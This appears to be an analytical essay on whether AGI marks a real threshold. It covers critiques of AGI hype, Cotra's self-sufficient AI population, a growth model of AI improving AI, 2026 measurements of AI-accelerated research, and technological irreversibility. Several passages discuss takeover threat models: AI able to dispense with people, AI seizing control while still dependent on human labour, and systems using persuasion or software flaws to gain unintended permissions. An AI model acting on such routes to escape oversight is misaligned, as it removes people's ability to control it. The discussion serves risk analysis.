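The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued more broadly in 2025 that the promise of imminent AGI keeps money flowing into data centres and computing power, which strengthens the few companies that already control them. It said the promise also gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do, and lets AGI take priority over everything else, because no other goal seems as important as building a machine that will supposedly solve every problem.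 AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate because people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. By that reasoning, the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve the problem.

AI Now thinks that people who warn of catastrophe also help to sell flawed AI systems by portraying them as all-powerful. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) makes a similar complaint about the "broken metaphors" behind both the panic and the hype. Sinha was responding to a speech at the United Nations in September 2026, in which President Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever won it would win.

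These critics are right that the story benefits the people who tell it, which is a reason to discount a company's statement that its own product is about to change history. But a claim that benefits the speaker can still be true. Oil companies, for example, gained from correctly saying that the world would need a lot of oil. As part of its case, AI Now also endorsed scholars who held that large models can only compress or remix what people have already made. That view is hard to reconcile with the solutions to open mathematical problems that AI produced in 2026.

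The companies' interests also conflict. Under their old contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying that declaration. Saying that AGI is a few years away helps a company raise money. Once the company might be judged to have built it, though, contract terms can take effect, and the company can be held to its promises and perhaps regulated. This may be one reason OpenAI now rarely uses the term.

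### "AGI is not a milestone"

The fullest argument against treating AGI as a threshold is *AGI is not a milestone*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025. It builds on their longer paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute the month before. That paper treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which could transform society but is nothing like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a company declared that it had built AGI, on any definition, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to act differently.

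Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no particular level of capability has special significance, and that nothing much would happen on the day a system reached AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which many people expect it to resemble. Building the bomb was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt an explosion and because the effects, the end of the war and a new world order, came quickly.

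The contrast is effective against anyone who imagines AGI as a detonation, but the Manhattan Project had also passed an earlier, quieter threshold. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got a pile of uranium and graphite to sustain a chain reaction. It produced about half a watt, and people walking past the building didn't notice. A threshold can be real and important even if the public cannot see it and nothing happens straight away. Fermi could recognise his because physicists could measure how many new fissions each fission caused, and knew that the reaction would sustain itself once that number reached one. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable quantity for AGI.

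Two things can be very different without a sharp boundary between them. No particular minute separates day from night, yet noon is very different from midnight. A world in which AI does almost all intellectual work could differ just as much from one in which it does none, even if historians never agreed on a date for the change. The vagueness of AGI is therefore not a good reason to think it unimportant. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to identify the last moment at which to stop, because a gradual change has no such moment.

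#### Diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that inventions change the economy slowly. An invention has this effect only through diffusion, its spread into use, which took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. People have to develop products, train staff, reorganise firms, and establish laws and norms that allow adoption. The Romans knew of steam power but had no industrial revolution, so the invention alone was not enough. Even during the Industrial Revolution, Narayanan and Kapoor note, annual growth averaged under 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it lasted.

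They apply the same reasoning to the supposed race between the United States and China. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so the knowledge doesn't stay secret. They estimate that Chinese companies are at most six to twelve months behind. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a lead of months matters little, and the country that uses AI more widely will gain more than the one that invents it first.

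O'Reilly, the technology publisher, offers a small example that supports the point about delay. Altman had disclosed that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 per cent of paying ones, used its reasoning models on a given day, even though they could switch to the better model with a click. But a company can remove that particular delay by letting the software choose the model, which hints at the main objection. An AI system that can write software, teach staff and redesign a workflow could help with its own adoption, whereas electricity could not rewire a factory or train the workers.

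Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the industry that produces AI by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. AI companies are not heavily regulated consumer businesses, they like new technology, and they are already automating as much of their own research as they can. They could also buy slow suppliers or build their own factories. Her argument is persuasive for a chip designer but much less so for a hospital, where patients, unions and courts have a say. How fast AI spreads probably depends on who has to agree to its use, so figures for the whole economy could look ordinary for years while one part changed very fast.

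#### Capability and power

The third premise concerns safety. Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability belongs to the system, but people decide how much power to give it. As an example of confusing the two, they cite Amodei's account of "powerful AI". It starts with proving theorems and writing novels, which are capabilities, then adds ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people, which a system can do only if someone allows it to.

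If that is right, people can remain in control of AI however capable it becomes, by keeping it as a tool under supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want this because deploying AI without adequate oversight is bad for business, and they want regulators to reinforce that incentive. They cite self-driving cars as a precedent.

One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that competition may take the choice away. Aguirre's executive has to approve the machine's advice because rivals approve theirs faster, and so loses power without ever deciding to hand it over. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works in cases like self-driving cars, where a crash is sudden and visible and people know which company to blame, so the company has a strong reason to be careful. But the executive's firm isn't harmed by relying on good advice, and any loss of human control falls on society as a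 whole. Armed forces are another hard case, because caution can mean losing to a less cautious enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they leave military AI for later essays.

Capability and power may not separate cleanly. Persuading people and finding flaws in software are capabilities, and a system could use them to acquire permissions nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this and similar objections in the longer paper. For the threshold claim, it is enough that safety, on their argument, depends on what people permit. If they are right, the cause for alarm would be a decision to let a system act without anybody checking, rather than a declaration of AGI.

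#### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise explains why nobody can agree on what AGI is. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects on the world, but they have to define it by a system's properties, which are only loosely related to those effects. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many definitions into three groups and find a fault in each.

Definitions of AGI by impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, capture what matters, but they describe the state of the world rather than the system itself. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they should not and will not do. No laboratory test of the system could settle that question. Definitions by internals depend on whether a machine really understands or reasons as people do. Researchers cannot observe this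 directly, and whenever they have used behaviour as a substitute, as in the Turing test, someone has built a system that passes without the qualities they were looking for. Definitions by behaviour rely on benchmarks, which are easy to score, but developers then improve the scores without necessarily making anything useful.

Tool use shows how far the second and third kinds can diverge. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a stronger version of o3, the OpenAI model that had set off the debate that spring. Language models were mediocre at chess, but this system would play better than any human by downloading a chess engine. It would be a superhuman player if judged by its behaviour, but a mediocre one if judged by its internals.

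They conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. When a company releases a system, its effects still depend on years of choices that nobody has yet made, so examining the system then could not reveal whether it would be transformative. This follows if AGI means whatever turns out to have transformed the world, but people can still act before they are certain. Doctors treat infections before the laboratory results come back, and OpenAI's charter required only a better-than-even chance. If some of the effects are irreversible, identifying AGI in retrospect would be too late to be useful, and people would need something else to watch for in advance.

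### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in Good's intelligence explosion. They grant that they could be wrong about it, and that if it turned out to be possible without limit, it could produce some discontinuities in AI's impact even while ordinary diffusion stayed slow. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture it, because a system could meet them and be far from recursive self-improvement, or be close to it without meeting them.

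Narayanan and Kapoor have since repeated and refined their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In May 2026 they responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but not their confidence about safety. In their renamed newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they acknowledge that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on making society more resilient.

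If a model becomes able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, the risk changes when the amateur gets access to the model, which may be the same day. Such a capability could be a threshold in the sense that, on their account, AGI is not.

Their wording on recursive self-improvement has varied. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying they did not think its arrival would be an exception to the usual patterns. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

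Narayanan went further in a short comment on figures that Anthropic published in September about how much of its research AI carries out. He warned against reading them as evidence of an intelligence explosion, because handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and none of this guarantees faster progress. Even if AI did every task anyone could specify, he expects that people would still do the essential work in between, which is hard to write down. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. But he thinks they could lose that control under "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with no such human involvement. He calls it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used.

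The Ezra Klein Show took the title of its October interview with him, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), from the capability argument. By then the most prominent critic of the AGI threshold had named a threshold of his own, and he disagreed with people like Cotra mainly about how likely the world was to reach it and how soon.

### Narrower thresholds

Toner also wants to replace the term AGI with something more specific. She compares the concept to a cloud, which is a useful landmark from a distance. Around the turn of the century, when AI systems could only do narrow tasks such as sorting post or detecting credit card fraud, "general" intelligence was a clear direction. The best systems of 2026 are inside the cloud. They exceed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the term is no longer a useful guide. She would have dropped it in 2022, when ChatGPT proved to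 be clearly general but not human-level.

People who predict that everything will change "once we have AGI" should, she argues, name the development they expect to cause the change and explain why it would. She offers four candidates:

- Fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive job losses that workers never recover from.
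- Self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else and could therefore dispense with them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status, which should change how people treat it.

The main improvement is that each candidate comes with a mechanism. Someone who doubts that adaptable AI would cause permanent unemployment can argue about labour markets without first settling what intelligence is. Because AI is much better at some tasks than others, the four candidates could also arrive decades apart and in any order. Some would be easier to recognise than others. A company can count how many of its research projects still need a human, but there is no accepted test for consciousness.

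Cotra worked out the third candidate in detail in January 2026. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To meet this standard, the systems would have to maintain the power grid, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to hold them. They would also have to keep finding new materials and energy sources for centuries as the old ones ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

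Cotra's definition avoids two of the faults that Narayanan and Kapoor found in the others. First, it does not assess a system in isolation. An AI that could run a power station but had no robots to do so would not count, so the standard includes power as well as capability, which Cotra regards as an advantage. Second, the definition is hard to weaken, since nobody is likely to announce self-sufficient AI just to please investors.

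It fits the meaning of "threshold" unusually well, too. Suppose machines could do every job in the chain except replacing one component in the lithography equipment that makes chips. Without people, the chips would wear out one by one and the population would die. Give the machines that last skill and they could carry on indefinitely. A small step makes an enormous difference, much as it did in Fermi's pile, where everything depended on whether each generation could more than replace itself. The step also bears on whether people could go back, because until then the machines need them. (AI systems might still take control of the world while depending on human labour, as Cotra points out, so self-sufficiency is not the earliest moment to worry about.)

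But nobody can run this thought experiment, so engineers would have to estimate which human jobs were indispensable, and an industry can misjudge this even when its people want the right answer. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, and a few people still do odd jobs in the supply chain, but nobody is quite sure how hard they would be to replace.

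## AI that improves AI as a tipping point

AI that improves AI is easier to express mathematically than the other narrower thresholds that might replace AGI. Suppose that better AI does research faster, and that this research produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. A small change in that rate can reverse the outcome, so the loop could give a threshold in the strict sense. This model adds growth rates to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

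### A model of the loop

Let *R* be the total amount of AI research that anyone has carried out so far, and let *S* be the capability of the best system. The model makes two assumptions. Capability is a power of cumulative research:

S = R^r

And once AI does all the research, new research accumulates at a rate proportional to capability, where *k* is a constant:

dR/dt = kS

The exponent *r* measures how strongly capability grows with research. Doubling the world's stock of research quadruples capability if *r* is 2, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if *r* is 0.8.

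To double S, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the systems doing the research are twice as capable and work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. This factor is below 1 when r is greater than 1, so the doublings speed up. They slow down if r is less than 1. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

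| Months needed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 14.3 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third doubling | 17.0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fourth doubling | 20.2 | 12 | 4.2 |
| First ten doublings together | 295 | 120 | 40 |

When r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. In the model, capability therefore becomes infinite in the middle of the fourth year, which is a mathematical singularity. No machine can be infinitely capable, so the model must fail before then. When r is 0.8, AI also keeps improving itself without end, but ten doublings take almost 25 years. Self-improvement alone is therefore a poor warning sign, since it happens in every column.

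### What the model leaves out

The model does not include physical limits. In reality, r would fall as systems approached the best performance their hardware allows, and the explosion would level off. Growth could still be very fast before then. If r stayed at 2 for five doublings, capability would rise 32-fold in about 34 months, compared with 60 months at a steady pace.

It also assumes that only capability limits the speed of research. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, data to train on and time to see results, and in 2026 people still do part of the work. A second exponent, *a*, can represent these limits. Each doubling of capability then multiplies the speed of research by 2^a instead of 2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. The loop accelerates only if a is greater than 1/r.

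When AI contributes nothing to research, a is zero. As AI takes over more of the work, a rises and may eventually pass the critical value, which is 0.5 if r is 2. In that case, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the one before when a is 0.4, and 7 per cent less time when a is 0.6. A series of small improvements in AI could therefore be enough to move the world from lengthening doubling times to shortening ones.

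Published estimates of r fall on both sides of one. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development was unusually well recorded, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). That range is too wide to determine which column of the table describes the world.

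### Harder problems

The economist Robin Hanson made the classic objection in the 1998 exchange about Vinge's concept. He argued that engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, whereas people who expect an explosion picture an engineer that makes itself 1 per cent smarter and then finds the next 1 per cent just as easy. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each further year adds less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Computers had made chip designers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the design work had become harder too.

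Hanson was right that improvements get harder, but the model already includes this. Each doubling takes more research than the last whatever the value of r. When AI does all the research, the loop slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before.

His own example of chips suggests that this isn't always so. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry had gone through about twenty doublings since then, so each took only about 15 per cent more research than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5 in the model. Chip progress did not explode because people, not chips, were doing the research, and people's abilities did not double every two years.

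The programmer Hal Finney gave Hanson a similar answer at the time. He suggested that computers might not yet have sped up progress because there was still too little computing power to matter compared with human brains. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy, growth at its existing rate would double the economy roughly every two years, which might not be what Vinge had in mind. That would still be very fast by historical standards, since world output took more than twenty years to double in the late twentieth century.

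Another part of Hanson's argument has held up better. He said that a single increase in the speed of thinking would raise economic output once but give no reason to expect faster growth afterward. A speed-up in research is therefore weak evidence of an explosion until it leads to another speed-up.

### Slow experiments

The philosopher Max More accepted in the same exchange that human-level AI would come, but doubted that much would happen immediately afterwards. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people, companies and machines. He also pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence but had not managed to build anything smarter.

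More's point about experiments is strong in medicine, where a drug trial can take years because patients' bodies take years to respond. It is weaker in AI research, where experiments run on computers that the laboratory controls and many finish within days. But these experiments use a great many chips, and working faster doesn't give a researcher more of them.

In the Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula from economics, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power if the two are equally important. Making researchers four times as fast with the same chips would then only double the speed of research. In the model above, this sets a at 0.5, so the loop accelerates only if r is greater than 2. If More's objection holds, there would therefore be no explosion at Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for r of 1.2, but there could still be one at the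 top of their range. Even without an explosion, a laboratory could still speed up its research by continuing to buy chips.

There is also a route to superintelligence that needs no feedback loop. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by its co-founder Shane Legg, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and others. According to *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the paper argues that growing computing power could produce superintelligence even if each system stayed at the human level. A thousand copies that multiply tenfold every year become 100 million in five years, and together they could do what no human organisation can. The paper also lists six obstacles. More had allowed for something similar, since he thought millions of fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". Superintelligence therefore remains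 possible even if r turns out to be too low for a tipping point of this kind.

### Abrupt and continuous takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In an abrupt takeoff, capability jumps to a much higher level without passing through the levels between, perhaps because of a single decisive discovery. In a continuous takeoff, AI passes through every intermediate level, though perhaps quickly. Vinge preferred the terms "hard" and "soft". In September 1998, he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. He thought the next most likely was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complicated software.

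Even if progress is continuous, it can be too fast to guarantee that anybody will have time to react. In the r = 2 column of the table, capability rises smoothly, yet the tenth doubling takes about two weeks.

Gradual change can still cross a threshold. In the Chicago experiment, Fermi's team pulled the last control rod out of the reactor in stages. After each stage but the last, the neutron count rose and levelled off. The final stage moved the rod only a little further, but this time the count kept rising until someone put the rod back.

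The critical value in the model works in the same way, but it is harder to tell whether it has been crossed. Fermi could see within minutes that the count wasn't levelling off. If AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 13 and 14 months when r is 0.9, and about 11.3 and 10.6 months when r is 1.1. The three doublings together take about 39 months in the first case and 34 in the second. Ordinary measurement noise could easily hide that difference, even though progress is slowing down for good in the first case and on course for an explosion about 16 years after the start in the second.

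### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the findings in detail.

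The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

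A single good invention can speed up AI progress without any feedback loop, so a faster pace doesn't prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested four measures of capability for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025.

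METR's reasons for the 80 per cent are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that even the change of pace is hard to see from outside. Public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability, when Anthropic released Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks unreleased models rule this out. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

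#### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. (Cotra works at METR, but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.)

Cotra's calculation has three steps. First, capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms, and AI mainly speeds up the algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra allows for two to three times. Second, finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Under the square-root rule, labour must be four to nine times as productive to make discoveries two to three times as fast. Third, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so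 the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate of the required increase in labour productivity to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report.

She compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. The figure is sensitive to her assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the second step would give about three to five instead of four to nine.

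A tenfold speed-up also requires that any tasks people still do at their old speed took up no more than a tenth of their time before. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". In later METR tests, covered in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. If people still have to make that kind of judgement, it would limit the speed of the whole loop, which is roughly the bottleneck Narayanan expects.

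METR nevertheless saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition assumes that the loop is already past its critical value, and a single doubling of speed can't show that it is.

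#### Three announcements that seem to conflict

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling of its pace, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

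Twice the old pace is a threshold in the regulator's sense, because nothing special happens to the research at exactly that speed. The condition about greater acceleration is closer to the model's tipping point, because it depends on whether each speed-up will lead to another.

Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about itself in October, reporting no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major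 factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

These statements can all be true. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may differ in how much AI helps their research. Anthropic's declaration is also about the future, while Google's October finding is about the past. The day before its filing, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A company can expect a series of models to produce a doubling without attributing it to any one of them.

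Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with his own laboratory's report, but the two don't contradict each other. The News International describes the approach he meant as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much looser use of "recursive self-improvement" than Narayanan's closed loop without people. AI can also be a major factor in progress without making progress faster. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Hanson said, a laboratory needs more and more research to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying it. The capability index would then rise in a straight line, though its growth would have slowed without AI. Seven weeks also passed between the first and fourth releases of Gemini 4, so the situation may have changed.

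The companies' interests affect how they word their statements. Anthropic was selling shares to the public, which obliged it to disclose risks but gave it an interest in looking far ahead of its rivals. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so its estimate deserves more weight than either company's statement. But the estimate covers one laboratory's work on tasks with clear answers over a single year.

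#### What would settle it

If a laboratory's last doubling of capability took 6 months instead of 12, the next few doublings will show whether r is above or below its critical value. In the fully automated model with r at 2, the next two doublings take about 4.2 and 3 months. With r at 0.8, they take about 7.1 and 8.5 months, and by the fourth the doubling time is back to 12 months. Hanson's one-time jump would look like this second case, a real acceleration that wears off over two or three years.

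Outsiders can't run this test properly because it requires measurements of algorithms and unreleased models, which are among the things Anthropic asked METR to leave out. Even insiders get the result late, because benchmark scores reflect research finished months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that the figures in the private version of that risk report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not yet been crossed. When Anthropic first filed to sell shares, in late October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later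 it amended the filing to say that this had already occurred.

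## What it means for a technological change to be irreversible

If a laboratory might notice a dangerous acceleration only after it has happened, it matters a lot whether people can still undo the results. Calling the results "irreversible" doesn't settle this, because people use the word both for changes that nobody could ever undo, such as breaking an egg, and for changes that would merely be expensive or unpopular to undo. Driving on the left looked almost as permanent in Sweden, where the roads and everybody's habits depended on it, but the whole country switched to the right one morning in 1967.

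Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make irreversibility the core of what they mean by "transformative" AI. Since it is hard to be sure that a change is irreversible even in theory, they speak of practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse once it has happened. They take three conditions from the economist Aviel Verbruggen:

- The effects last a long time.
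- Revoking the change is impossible or extremely costly.
- The change creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent.

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. The difficulty of going back also changes with time. Whether AGI is irreversible therefore depends on how hard it would be to undo and on who would bear the burden.

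Whether something has an equivalent depends on why people value it. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, give the example of a broken pair of escargot tongs. For most people a new pair is equivalent, because they value tongs only for gripping snails. A community that loses a sacred grove may not accept newly planted trees as a replacement, however healthy, because it valued that particular grove.

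Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then distinguish three levels of transformation by how broad and how extreme the irreversible change is.

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical parallel | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Existing AI, used more widely for surveillance or in swarms of armed drones |
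| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Machines that people operate by talking to them, or that learn to make decisions from recorded data |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, so much that measures of human welfare change radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that do most economically relevant tasks, or that automate much of science |

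AGI belongs in the bottom row, but it isn't necessary even there, because many specialised systems could together do the same work. So if the scheme is right, AI could change the world irreversibly several times before anyone builds AGI.

AI also belongs in the bottom row if it undoes something people had thought permanent, such as the inequalities that colonialism left between nations. Whether a change is irreversible therefore depends on the tools people have. AGI might make some changes permanent and older ones reversible, at least for whoever controls it.

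### Testing the definition

Electricity counts as practically irreversible because, although any government could switch off its grid, doing without electricity would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale by disrupting healthcare and international trade. In 1890, a city that disliked its new electric lamps could still have gone back to gas. Electricity became irreversible because people spent the following century building hospitals, water pumps and banks that depend on it.

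Hardly anybody's daily life depends on nuclear weapons, but they changed incentives, because a great power must now plan for the possibility that its enemy will use one. A government cannot escape this by dismantling its own weapons while others keep theirs. The change is therefore irreversible for one country acting alone, but less clearly so for all the nuclear powers acting together.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as their milder example of a "locked in" technology, but it arguably fails their own test. Anyone can change the layout on a computer in a minute, and other layouts do the same job. Few people bother, because the gain is small and most other keyboards they use will still be QWERTY. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, separates the capacity to reverse a decision from the intent to do so, and typists lack only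 the intent. Such an arrangement can last for centuries, but it would end if enough people had a good reason to end it.

Human extinction satisfies the motivated-group test in an odd way, since no group would be left to try to reverse it. It is harder to say whether a functional equivalent could replace what was lost. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance above 50 per cent that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if people died out and most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. Together, these estimates leave at most about a one in four chance that it stays empty. They are only guesses, since we know of just one species that has built a technological civilisation. Still, a later civilisation might be an adequate substitute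 for someone who cares only that some civilisation exists, though not for someone who cares about human beings.

### Technologies that people gave up

Morrison (2025) objects to the claim that the AI "genie" cannot go back into its bottle, arguing that other technologies have done so. His example is a fleet of battery-powered taxis that operated in London in 1897, with batteries that could be swapped at stations within minutes, but soon disappeared. Electric taxis have since returned to London, however, so people had stopped using the technology without losing the ability to revive it.

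Leaded petrol is a better example of a technological change that was reversed. Drivers all over the world depended on it for decades, and anyone can still look up how to make the additive, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Refiners had other ways to keep engines from knocking, carmakers could adapt their engines, and inspectors could easily test what a filling station sold. In Verbruggen's terms, leaded petrol had a functional equivalent and the cost of revoking it was bearable.

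South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them at the end of the Cold War. They were easier to give up because the programme was small, the economy didn't depend on it, and the military threats that had motivated it were receding. Even so, South Africa kept some of the means to start again. According to Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the course*, its policymakers understood irreversibility narrowly, as making the bomb material unavailable for military use and placing it under international safeguards. The country still has its highly enriched uranium and has not given up the right to enrich more. Ritchie thinks no process can guarantee that a determined state won't rearm, so he considers "adequate" irreversibility a more useful aim than "total" irreversibility. A ban on AGI would face the same problem, because it too would have to be hard to reverse.

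Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects many more cases of restraint, including a 250-year firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because weapons that nobody built get little attention. He is probably right, but many of his examples are technologies that nobody finished developing. They are evidence that people can avoid a technology, which is easier than giving it up once everyone uses it.

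Maas also doubts that the conditions that favoured restraint hold for AI. Restraint was more likely when a technology needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. AI has had paying customers at every stage, and rival companies in several countries develop it.

### Four things that could be irreversible about AGI

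People who call AGI irreversible often argue that nobody can uninvent it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put them back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He imagines a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Survivors would remember the method even after civilisation collapsed, and if they forgot it, later physicists would rediscover it.

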